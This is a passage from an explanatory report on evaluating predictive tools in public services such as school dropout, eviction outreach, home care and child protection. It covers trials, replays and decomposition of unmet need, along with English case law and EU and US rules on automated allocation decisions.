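The simpler model does so well because of segregation. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. By the study's figures, about 6,500 students in each year group do not graduate on time, so around 650 of them attend those five schools. Raising the schools' graduation rates from about 70% to the state average of 90% would produce around 430 more graduates a year. If the high-risk label really added 5 points for everyone who received it, it would produce around 360. Improving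 five schools that much would be very hard, but it would also help students whom nobody had labelled. The researchers warn against applying their findings to places with different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

### Evictions in St. Louis

In St. Louis, individual predictions were far more useful. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, studied door-to-door visits that tell tenants about help with avoiding eviction. They had court records of eviction cases and risk scores for 26,770 residential properties in the city and surrounding county. One policy sent canvassers to every property in the neighbourhoods with the most trouble, and another sent them only to the high-risk properties in the same kind of neighbourhood. Each visit cost 1 unit, and moving to another neighbourhood cost more.

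In one scenario, canvassers had enough money to visit every property in three neighbourhoods of the county, and a visit cut the chance of eviction by 30%. Visiting all those properties prevented an expected 12 evictions, while spending the same amount on high-risk properties prevented 67. Targeting individual properties also did better in almost every other scenario. The exception was in the county, when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods was extremely expensive and canvassers had to visit properties strictly in order of risk, so they often had to travel between neighbourhoods.

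The study involved no actual door-knocking. The 30% effect is an assumption, and the expected evictions come from risk scores that the researchers had adjusted to match observed rates. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the scores. But court records also show a gap between high-risk properties and the rest. About 25% of the county's high-risk properties had an eviction case within the three months studied, compared with 0.5% of the others.

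That gap explains much of the difference from Wisconsin. There, 32 of 100 students chosen by school and district would not graduate on time, compared with 39 of 100 chosen by individual score. In the county, about three of 100 properties chosen at random would have an eviction case, compared with 25 of 100 chosen by score. Choosing properties in the worst neighbourhoods would find more cases than choosing at random, but most tenants there are still not about to be evicted. When a problem is rare and scattered, a programme that visits everyone makes nearly all its visits to people who don't have the problem.

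Mashiat and colleagues also compared their assumptions with Shirali's. In Shirali's model, an agency pays to identify individuals but pays nothing extra to reach people who are spread out. It also already knows who is best off and excludes them even when it helps whole areas. These assumptions may fit a school district that sends money to schools, but they don't fit canvassers, who spend time on every door. St. Louis also had lower mathematical inequality than its reputation suggests, because its high-risk properties are spread across many neighbourhoods even though it is among the most segregated cities in the United States.

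An agency can use its past records to find out which case it resembles. It needs to know how many people in its worst areas had the problem, how many people with the highest individual scores had it, and how much it costs to collect the scores.

### The case against predicting individuals

Some researchers object to individual prediction for reasons beyond its cost. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. According to Jacobsen and Kohli's summary of this line of work, such systems often fail to do what they are meant to do.

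Critics argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision because it does not show what help would achieve, as with Austria's employment algorithm. They also argue that records may measure something other than what matters, as the foster-care scores did once they determined foster parents' pay. Critics add that many social outcomes are too hard to predict for decisions based on forecasts to be legitimate, and that a person can dispute a fact about her past much more easily than a forecast of her future.

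Defenders can answer the first argument when help works about equally well for everyone at risk. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) called these cases "prediction policy problems", because the agency only needs to know who is at risk. Agencies need evidence to tell whether a programme is such a case, and few have checked. In Wisconsin, the researchers found no sign that the label's effect differed between groups of students, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a difference.

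Low accuracy is a weaker objection when the alternative is worse. The German model explained only 15% of the variation in unemployment, but with room for 10% of people in the programme, it identified 28% of those at risk, whereas a lottery would have identified 10%. Someone the model ranked wrongly still needs a way to correct her data and have a person look at her case, however accurate the model is on average.

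Helping whole areas still relies on prediction, because it uses each resident's address to estimate her need. The model without individual data gave every Wisconsin student in the same environment the same score, so a struggling student in a good district could not have moved up the ranking by showing that she was struggling. But with this approach the agency collects much less personal information and can explain its decision in a sentence. Schools can also use the money for smaller classes or better buildings, which cannot be allocated by scoring individual students.

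The two sides have since worked together on *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), whose many co-authors include Wang, Kapoor and Perdomo. The paper treats a prediction and the help that follows it as one problem. One of its examples is Wisconsin's dropout prediction system, which ran until 2023. The state told schools to attend to high-risk students first, but gave them no rules about how to help those students and did not systematically record what they did. After more than ten years of scores, Wisconsin therefore had good evidence about which students were likely to drop out, but almost none about what help would have kept them in school.

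## How can an evaluation separate the tool's effect from the effect of the limits around it?

An agency can avoid the gap in Wisconsin's evidence by separately measuring the tool's output (the score or class), the official's decision, the benefit the person receives, and what happens to that person afterwards.

In the home-care scheme, with its 50 places, the four results might look like this.

| Level | Result |
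|---|---|
| Output | The tool's top 50 include 30 people in high need |
| Decision | Officials replace some names, and the final 50 include 33 people in high need |
| Benefit delivered | Ten of the 50 cannot find a care worker, so 26 people in high need receive care |
| What became of the person | Care cuts their risk of entering a care home within a year from 40% to 30%, so about three fewer enter one |

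The officials improved on the tool's result by three people, and the shortage of care workers then reduced it by seven. An evaluator who looked only at the decisions would report a success, while one who looked only at care-home admissions would see a small effect and might blame the tool. But even with a perfect tool, only 40 people would have found a care worker, and about four fewer would have entered a care home. Better ranking could have prevented only one or two more admissions.

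The benefits people receive often don't match the decisions made about them, as happened at the foster-care agency that had too few good homes to follow its own assessments.

### Splitting the unmet need

Of the 200 people in high need, 170 get no place. A perfect tool would give all 50 places to people in high need and still leave 150 without one. So the shortage seems to account for 150 of the 170, and the imperfect ranking for the other 20.

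That split corrects the ranking first. The evaluator could instead keep the old tool and add places until there are 200, one for each person in high need. Under the Gaussian model, the scheme would then reach about 90 of them, and unmet need would fall from 170 to 110. In this order, the shortage of places accounts for only 60 of the 170, and the ranking for the other 110.

| What the evaluator changes | Due to places | Due to ranking |
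|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking first, then 200 places | 150 | 20 |
| 200 places first, then perfect ranking | 60 | 110 |
| Places for all 1,000 applicants | 170 | 0 |

The answers differ because the same tool does more damage in a larger scheme, up to a point. With 50 places, it can waste at most 50. With 200, it wastes about 110. If everyone gets a place, the ranking doesn't affect who gets one.

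An evaluator can report the first two rows together as three numbers. Better ranking alone would reach 20 more people, and more places alone would reach 60 more. The remaining 90 get care only if the agency does both. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made gives 105 for places and 65 for ranking, but the average hides the range and doesn't help the agency with any decision it has to make.

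Which figure is useful depends on whether the budget can change. If it is fixed for the year, a new tool could reach at most 20 more people. If the legislature has already agreed to pay for 200 places, a better tool could reach up to 110 more. Publishing the range also protects readers from selective reporting, since a minister defending the budget would prefer to publish the 110 and a company defending its tool would prefer the 20.

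### Accuracy at the real cut-off

Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person in the target group above a randomly chosen person outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC summarizes performance across every possible cut-off, but an agency uses only one.

Suppose Tool A picks out 50 of 1,000 applicants, 30 of whom are in high need, and cannot tell the other 950 apart. Tool B divides the same applicants into an upper group of 400, with 160 people in high need, and a lower group of 600, with 40 in high need, but cannot rank anyone within either group.

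| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| People in high need reached with 50 places | 30 | 20 |
| People in high need reached with 400 places | about 93 | 160 |

Tool B has a much higher AUC, but Tool A is better for this scheme. If the scheme grew to 400 places, Tool B would be better. An evaluator should therefore calculate precision and recall at the number of places the agency has, and repeat the calculation for any number it might soon have. Precision and recall measure only a tool's output, so they would be the same even if officials ignored the tool.

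### Replaying past cases

An agency with good records can rerun last year's applications under different conditions. The evaluator first keeps the tool fixed and varies the number of places, then keeps the places fixed and varies the tool. The result is a small piece of the welfare surface. Using the tools with 60% and 70% precision at 50 places, the scheme would serve these numbers of people in high need:

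| | 50 places | 75 places |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 30 | 42 |
| Better tool | 35 | 49 |

The better tool adds five people when there are 50 places and seven when there are 75. Increasing the places from 50 to 75 adds 12 people with the old tool and 14 with the better one.

A replay costs little to run and puts nobody at risk, but it assumes that the same people would have applied and that officials would have followed the ranking. A scheme with shorter queues may attract people who had not thought it worth applying. A replay also can't show how refused applicants would have fared with care, so the evaluator has to assume a value for their outcomes and should try several.

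### A simple rule, a lottery and the old way of deciding

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. In Johnson County, Kansas, a crisis team can contact 100 extra people a month to offer mental-health care. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, built a model to find people who had left jail and were likely to return. They judged the model on the 100 people it ranked highest, to match the team's capacity.

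Of those 100 people, 82 went back to jail within a year. Ranking people by how often they had been in jail during the previous year would have found about 73 such people, and a lottery would have found about 17. Most of the gain over a lottery therefore came from facts that a clerk could look up.

A lottery can also show whether a gain comes from a larger budget or from better use of it. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) studies agencies that can pay to check some cases before deciding whom to help. Checking cases picked by lottery raised precision only from 35% to 39% in one comparison and from 60% to 65% in another. Choosing the cases carefully on the same budget nearly doubled the best model's precision.

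For an agency thinking of replacing its way of deciding, the most important comparison is between the new tool and the old method. Amsterdam made this comparison for Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

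After Amsterdam reweighted the cases in the training data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often in tests. The city then tried the model on live applications from April to July 2023, with an employee checking the results, according to its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, Pulitzer Center reports. The earlier tests were useful, but they did not predict how the model would behave with new applicants.

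Comparisons based on past cases are limited when an agency learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, and caseworkers presumably chose many of those because something looked wrong. The records contain little information about errors in applications that nobody suspected. Investigating a small random sample would fill that gap, but the agency would then investigate some people it had no reason to suspect.

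### Overrides and waiting lists

A log of overrides can show why the tool's output and the final decision differ, if officials record their reasons. Suppose the tool recommends care for 50 people and officials turn down 12, an override rate of 24%. If the recorded reasons are that eight people had no provider nearby, three had moved in with relatives and one seemed to have the wrong score, only the last case is evidence of a mistake by the tool.

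The log should also record the official's own judgment before she saw the score, how many cases she had that day and whether a place was open. Without those facts, an evaluator can't tell whether she agreed with the tool or lacked the time to question it. Officials may also write the reasons that their managers want to read, and even a full log doesn't show whether the official or the tool was right. To find that out, somebody has to follow up a sample of the cases, including those in which the official accepted the tool's result.

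Waiting-list records cover the step from the decision to the benefit. For each person, the agency needs the dates of the application, assessment, decision, offer and first service, and the amounts assessed and paid. These would show whether people lose more from waiting for an assessor, waiting for a place or receiving a reduced payment. The records leave out people who never applied and often those who gave up or died, and may include people who would not qualify. A survey of the wider population can find people who never applied, but it costs far more than reading the agency's own files.

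### A trial that changed only what officials saw

Records can't show what officials would have done without the tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied this with a randomised trial in child protection. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate, and they choose about 30%. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal into foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

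For 17 months from November 2020, chance determined which households' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children.

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Output | AUC of 0.76 for predicting removal |
| Decision | Teams investigated about 30% of families with or without scores, and scores did not lead them to investigate more high-scoring children |
| Benefit delivered | Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without scores |
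| What became of the child | Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower |

The teams did not carry out more investigations, so extra capacity cannot explain the improvement. The clearest evidence comes from the children they decided not to investigate. Nobody visited these children, so differences in their later hospital records can only reflect which children the teams left out. When teams could see the scores, the children they did not investigate had less serious hospital records afterwards, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

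An evaluator who measured only how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new report. The teams' notes mentioned siblings or custody about four percentage points more often when scores were available.

The evidence for better health is good but not conclusive. The main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment and improved by 0.05 standard deviations. A difference that large would happen by chance a little under 5% of the time if the tool had no effect. For injuries alone, that probability was about 7%. The researchers registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them. However, a fault hid the scores of about one in nine of the children whose scores should have been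 visible, and those children fared about the same as the group without scores.

Grimon and Mills also replayed the cases with the algorithm deciding alone, assuming it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the teams had made the same choice, the researchers knew the child's outcome. Where only the teams had investigated a child, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Teams with scores still did better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

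A second replay ranked children by the harm they later suffered, information no real tool would have. With the same 30% of families investigated, this perfect ranking beat the teams only if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, which is roughly the gap in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. The trial does not show what would have happened if the county had investigated 40% of families.

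### A trial that changed only the help

The Johnson County trial measured the effect of extra outreach rather than the effect of the risk score. Everyone in it had a score, and the researchers randomly assigned people to receive the outreach or only the county's usual services. They gave 40 of the 100 monthly places to people at the top of the risk range, 40 to people in the middle and 20 to people near the bottom, because they suspected that the people at highest risk might need more than a phone call and a visit.

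The outreach turned out to help that group most. After a year, these were the results for people at highest risk:

| | Without outreach | Change with outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental-health services | 16% | up 10.8 points |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | down 6.0 points |
| Returned to jail | 51% | down 3.7 points |
| Days in jail | 44 | down 12 |

Only the increase in service use was clearly more than chance. For returns to jail, the margin of error ran from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 5. Effects at the lower risk levels were small and inconsistent. The pandemic also interfered with the study, because the team replaced home visits with letters, and jail bookings in the county fell by about 40%.

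This trial tested the outreach and not the model, since it did not compare the people the model chose with those a simpler rule would have chosen. A rough calculation suggests that the choice of rule matters little there. For every 100 people chosen, the model identified nine more who would return to jail than a count of past bookings did. The outreach seemed to prevent about 7% of returns. If it works equally well for everyone who would otherwise return, reaching those nine additional people prevents less than one return to jail for every 100 people contacted.

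### Shortages inside a trial

A trial can mislead if the people in it compete for the same places. Suppose the home-care scheme shows officials scores for a random half of its 1,000 applicants and fills its 50 places from the whole list. Officials may feel surer about applicants with scores and give them 35 of the places. The scored half will look better off, although officials have only moved places from one half to the other. Grimon and Mills tested for this problem by checking whether children without scores did worse on days when many other children had scores. They found no sign of it, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

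The agency can avoid the problem by giving each office its own places and choosing by lottery which offices get the tool. If every office will eventually get it, the lottery can set the order, and the offices still waiting serve as the comparison. A national budget cut would then affect both groups equally. But if offices receive extra staff along with the tool, the trial measures the combined effect. To separate them, the agency would need four groups of offices, one for each combination of old or new tool and 50 or 75 places, as in the replay above. This is the most direct way to measure both effects, but it needs many offices and a government willing to hand out places by lottery.

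Too few staff can also hide a real effect. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, studied programmes in which participants sometimes need help from staff, such as patients who stop taking their medicine. Researchers usually recruit more participants to make a trial more sensitive, but if the number of staff stays the same, participants wait longer for help and the measured effect shrinks. Beyond a certain point, adding participants makes the trial less likely to detect an effect.

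Boutilier and colleagues discuss a trial that offered heart-attack survivors reminders, prizes and staff support, and found no benefit. Later analysis showed that patients whom staff reached quickly were more likely to start taking their medicine again. A finding of no effect may therefore reflect the staffing rather than the programme, and Boutilier and colleagues want every such trial to report how long people waited for help. The same caution applies to a trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe, of early-warning systems in 73 American schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly and nothing else had changed, but the schools had also struggled to put the systems into use.

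The design of a trial can also change how officials respond to a tool. An official who sees a score in every case may rely on it more than one who sees scores only occasionally. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates such design choices using data from an earlier experiment with a judge, and shows that they can distort the estimate of a tool's effect. An agency should run its trial under conditions as close as possible to those planned for normal use.

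### Joining results from separate studies

Few agencies can run a trial that covers all four levels, so they usually combine a developer's accuracy test with somebody else's study of how officials use such tools. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why two sound studies may not support a conclusion when combined. They have to cover the same system, people, conditions, outcome and period. The Australian department's trial of its home-care questionnaire fails on at least the system and the period, because it used an earlier version of the tool.

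Even studies that match can mislead. Suppose that out of 100 cases, Tool A gets 10 wrong and Tool B gets six wrong. If officials never spoil a correct result, then

share of wrong decisions = share of wrong outputs × share of those that officials miss

Tool A makes 10 mistakes in every 100 cases, but they are obvious, such as classing a bedridden man as independent, and officials miss only 10% of them. Tool B makes about six, but they are subtle, and officials miss 80%. Tool A therefore leads to one wrong decision per 100 cases and Tool B to almost five. A study that pooled both tools would find that officials miss 36% of mistakes. Applying that rate to each tool predicts 3.6 wrong decisions for A and 2.2 for B, so the agency would buy the worse tool. The prediction is wrong, even though the accuracy figures and the pooled rate are correct, because officials miss mistakes at a different rate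 for each tool.

Reynolds also describes how an agency can avoid this problem by sampling its own cases and measuring the mistakes that remain after officials have reviewed them. Such a study doesn't depend on the developer's test, although it wouldn't show how well the tool works elsewhere.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, recommend writing down the setting before choosing any measure. The agency asks staff, managers and the people affected what matters to them, and records the workload, the incentives and the points at which someone makes a decision. Otherwise, they warn, evaluators may credit or blame the model for effects of the workflow. For example, evaluators could attribute effects of the 1% target for rehabilitation stays to the model.

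### When testing the model alone is enough

People who argue for more evaluation in real settings would still keep model tests. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, acknowledge that benchmarks, which give every system the same set of tasks, are popular because they are quantitative and easy to run at scale. Evaluators can compare two tools on the same 10,000 past cases in an afternoon. The Colorado trial took 17 months and still had too few children to detect even a large change in foster-care placements. Most local agencies could not run a trial like this, and the tool may have changed by the time they finished.

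Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, recommend that an organisation check first whether the model works, then whether people use the product, then whether it changes what they think or do, and only then pay for a study of its final effects. They advise funders not to demand that last study too early. An organisation can reject a model at the first stage if its ranking of applicants fills a home-care scheme's 50 places no better than a lottery would.

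Model tests also help to assign responsibility. A developer controls the formula but not the number of places, so it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for a waiting list. In West Virginia, an unchanged test result would have given an investigator reason to look at the officials who had stopped approving extra requests. In Idaho, the flaws in the data were enough to reject the formula, so there was no need to trace what had happened to each person.

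Testing the model alone is enough to reject a bad tool, check that an update has not broken a working one, or settle a claim about the formula itself. It can also be enough to choose between two tools if officials treat both the same way and miss the same share of each tool's mistakes, but the agency needs at least a small study of decisions to know that they do.

A claim that a tool will get care to more people or keep them out of care homes is not enough. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that benchmarks are often used to set minimum standards but rarely define what would be adequate for a particular policy. A precision of 60% may be good enough for offering a phone call, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but far too low for withdrawing someone's home care.

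## May an agency let money decide, and what must it explain?

If an evaluation shows that a woman lost her home care because of a shortage of money, and not because of the tool, she may ask whether the agency was allowed to let that happen. The answer depends largely on what the legislature promised her. An agency that has only a power to provide care can refuse people when its funds run out, but an agency with a duty to meet each person's needs cannot. It can, however, try to reach the same result by deciding that she needs less. English courts have argued since the 1990s about whether an agency may do this.

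### Barry and the meaning of need

Michael Barry was in his late seventies and lived alone in Gloucestershire. He had had a slight stroke and several heart attacks. In 1992 the county council assessed him as needing meals on wheels four days a week and home care twice a week, including shopping, laundry and cleaning. A visit in 1993 confirmed these needs. In September 1994 the council wrote that it would stop the cleaning and laundry because central government had cut its funding by £2.5 million and it could not meet demand.

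Under section 2 of the Chronically Sick and Disabled Persons Act 1970, a council had to arrange services for a disabled person once it was satisfied that this was necessary to meet the person's needs. Nobody disputed that a lack of money was no excuse after that point, but there was disagreement about whether the council could take money into account when deciding whether the services were necessary.

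The first court ruled that the council had acted unlawfully by withdrawing services without reassessing people, but that it could consider its resources when it reassessed them. The council then reassessed about 1,500 people, and the number receiving services fell to 1,060. Barry appealed against the ruling on resources and won by two judges to one. He then lost by three to two in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in *Regina v. Gloucestershire County Council and the Secretary of State for Health* (1997).

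Lord Nicholls, in the majority, reasoned that a council can judge need only against some standard, and that a sensible standard weighs what a service costs against how much it would improve the person's life. Because the same cost matters more to a council with less money, the council may set a stricter standard when money is short. Lord Clyde added that people reason this way at home, since someone with little money has to need a thing very much before buying it. He also thought the Act's list of services, which included holidays and outings, was too long for Parliament to have meant councils to provide them all at any cost.

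Lord Lloyd, dissenting, answered that a council's budget can limit what it provides but cannot be used to measure a person's needs. A child needs new shoes even if the parents cannot afford them. The council's tables matched degrees of disability and isolation to levels of service without mentioning resources, so need could be assessed without considering resources. And if a council could raise the threshold for need whenever it ran short of money, the duty Parliament had imposed would become only a power. Lord Nicholls thought the courts could prevent that by striking down any decision that no reasonable council would make, but a council can meet that standard very easily.

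The majority was right that cost affects any standard of need, since nobody assesses people as needing every service that might help them a little. But that does not mean this year's local budget should set the standard. Lord Nicholls considered basing the standard on the weight any reasonable council would give to cost, but rejected this because an imaginary council has no definite budget. A single national threshold, which England later adopted, would avoid that difficulty.

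*Barry* also has limits. A year later, the House of Lords held in *In re T (A Minor)* (1998) that East Sussex could not cut a sick girl's home tuition from five hours a week to three to save money. The law defined a suitable education by the child's age, ability, aptitude and special needs, none of which depends on a council's budget. An agency could therefore consider money when applying a vague standard such as "necessary", but not when applying one that refers only to the person.

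### From points to a care budget

English councils often pay people a yearly sum to arrange their own care. Many estimate the sum with a points formula called a resource allocation system. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012) describes how one worked.

Cambridgeshire council gave points to each of a person's needs, added them up and looked up the total in a table. Points were worth more at higher totals. One point was worth £455 a year, while the maximum of 55 points was worth £61,000, compared with about £25,000 at a flat £455 a point. The council had built the table from the records of 260 people who already received payments, attributing part of each person's payment to each of their needs. If the council had been underpaying those people, its table would have set the next applicant's payment too low as well.

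KM was a 26-year-old man who was born without eyes and had learning difficulties and autism. He scored 62 points, above the maximum, so the council used a second calculator, which added money if a person needed a carer awake at night, two carers at once or a carer with special skills. The estimates for him varied widely, although everyone agreed that all his needs were critical.

| Estimate | How it arose | Yearly sum |
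|---|---|---|
| Council, May 2009 | £61,000 from the table plus £6,000 from the second calculator | £67,000 |
| Independent social worker, December 2009 | Costed what the family wanted | £157,000 |
| Council, January 2010 | £61,000 from the table plus £24,000 from the second calculator | £85,000 |
| KM's claim in court | What he asked the judges to award | £120,000 |
| Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment | The table, if the council had counted a reasonable amount of help from KM's mother | About £46,000 |

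KM lost the case. The judges accepted the formula as a starting point, provided that a council then costed the person's services in reasonable detail and adjusted the figure. KM's council estimated that £85,000 would buy 14 hours of specialist care a day and leave £10,000 for activities. The judges thought any mistakes had probably been in KM's favour.

They were much less impressed by the council's explanations. The council took five months to explain how it had reached £85,000, and in that time it received a series of solicitors' letters and attended a mediation. It never properly set out its own estimate of what his carers would cost. The judges let the decision stand only because the evidence in court had by then filled the gaps, and a fresh decision might have given him less.

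For ordinary cases, the judges endorsed a short list of reasons: the services the person requires, the hours assumed for each and the assumed hourly cost. The person could use this list to check whether the money buys the care, though it would not show how many points a need carries. This matters because, as Lord Wilson noted, a shortfall is harder to see in a lump sum than in services that fail to arrive. Disability Rights UK welcomed the judgment in *Councils told to do their sums properly* (2012), arguing that many disabled people struggle to challenge decisions when they cannot see how a council reached them.

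### What the Care Act 2014 changed

The judges in KM's case broke the council's task into four questions and said where the council could consider a shortage of money. For adults in England, the Care Act 2014 replaced section 2 of the 1970 Act from April 2015 and changed some of the answers.

| Question for the council | Could its shortage of money count in 2012? | Can it under the Care Act? |
|---|---|---|
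| What needs does the person have? | Left open, though Lady Hale doubted it | No |
| Which of those needs must the council meet? | Yes | No, because national criteria decide |
| Which services would meet them? | Only to choose a cheaper service that still met the need | Much the same |
| What would those services cost? | No | No, because the budget must cover the cost of meeting the needs |

Lady Hale thought in 2012 that the majority in *Barry* had probably meant only that a council could decide which needs it had to meet. The government had read the case more broadly. In 2000 a minister told Parliament that councils could take their resources into account when assessing needs as well as when deciding on services (Hansard, 2000).

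Before the Care Act, each council sorted needs into four bands, from critical to low, and chose which bands to fund. Cambridgeshire did not fund moderate or low needs. Birmingham tried to fund only critical needs, but a court ruled in 2011 that it had reached that decision unlawfully. Lady Hale called it "unpalatable" that the same need could qualify for help in one area but not in another.

Ministers now set a minimum for the whole country, so a council that is short of money can no longer raise the threshold. An adult qualifies if an impairment or illness leaves her unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, such as washing or eating properly, and this significantly affects her wellbeing. The council must give her written reasons for its decision on eligibility and, if it will meet her needs, a personal budget that states the cost.

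Cost still affects the result, because ministers considered the national cost when they chose the threshold. A council can also read the word "significantly" strictly, so budget pressure can influence the assessment, as it does with other entitlements.

### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

English law also allows an official with a discretion to follow a policy, but the official must still consider a case that the policy may not fit. Lawyers call a breach of this rule fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, because officials could adopt even a very precise rule as long as they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

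Suppose an agency has discretion over who gets home care, and its policy is to refuse everyone who scores below 74. A 78-year-old woman scores 71, then writes that her husband, who did all the cooking, has just died. An official must read her letter and consider making an exception, though he may still refuse. If the software doesn't let him change the result, the agency is probably breaking the rule that it must consider exceptions.

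The rule protects her only where the law leaves the decision-maker some discretion. Australia has a similar rule, but section 81-10 of its Aged Care Rules assigns one funding class to each set of answers, so an assessor who applies that class is obeying the law. She could argue that an answer was wrong, or that the Rules exceed the power the Aged Care Act gives ministers. Otherwise she has to persuade the government or Parliament to restore the discretion, which the Ombudsman recommended doing.

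Legislatures often remove discretion without using an algorithm, and they can have good reasons. Claimants need 8 points to get the daily living part of Britain's Personal Independence Payment, and no official can award it to someone with 7. This rules out sympathetic exceptions, but it also protects claimants from an official's moods. The regulations list the points for each answer, so claimants can dispute them one by one. The Australian Rules, by contrast, omitted the regression equations that help to decide the class. A legislature that forbids exceptions has a stronger duty to publish the whole formula, because claimants can then appeal only by disputing the inputs.

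### What European rules require

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit-scoring judgment of 2023, which mattered in the dispute over Austria's employment algorithm, extended these rules to scores on which someone else relies heavily. In February 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled on what the information must contain, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check rated her credit too low. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. A company that pleads trade secrecy has to show the material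 to a regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

In a home-care scheme, that ruling would probably cover the cut-off but not the budget. The woman with 71 points ranked 64th for 50 places. She would have got a place if she had scored three more points, which would have met the cut-off of 74, or if the scheme had had 14 more places. The court's suggestion covers telling her about the points, because that concerns her own data, but it doesn't require the agency to mention the number of places.

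If an official made a real decision after seeing the score, the rules on automated decisions may not apply at all.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes as high-risk those systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Before using one, a public agency has to assess its impact on fundamental rights under Article 27. The assessment must describe:

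- the process in which the agency will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the people it is likely to affect and the risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Budgets, quotas and numbers of places are not on the list. An agency could describe its waiting list as part of the process, but if it didn't, it would be hard to show that it had broken the law. The amended article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire for these assessments. A question about how many eligible people the programme can serve would fill part of the gap without new legislation.

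None of this binds agencies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

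Article 86 gives a person affected by a high-risk system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision". This wording is broader than the GDPR's, since a shortage of places could well be a main element of a refusal. The right's starting date is uncertain. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk starts only in December 2027, so an agency could argue that the right covers nothing until then.

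The Act could also conflict with a ban on overrides like Australia's. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate, to disregard or reverse its output. An EU country whose law tied benefits to an AI system's result would have to explain how its officials could do that.

The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it may not apply to simpler tools such as a points table drawn up by officials.

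### What American federal guidance requires

Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by OMB, the White House budget office, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to government services. AI used to decide on federal benefits or allocate care in public insurance is presumed to be high-impact.

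Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test a system before using it and assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on civil rights. They must also train its operators, monitor it and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

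The cost analysis covers what the AI costs and saves. No item covers the programme's budget, number of places or cut-off. The closest requirement is to reassess a system after a significant modification, which includes a change in the conditions of its use. A change like West Virginia's, which turned an unchanged figure from an estimate into something close to a limit, would plausibly count. However, the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and a state runs West Virginia's programme. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems and summaries of waivers, but not the impact assessments.

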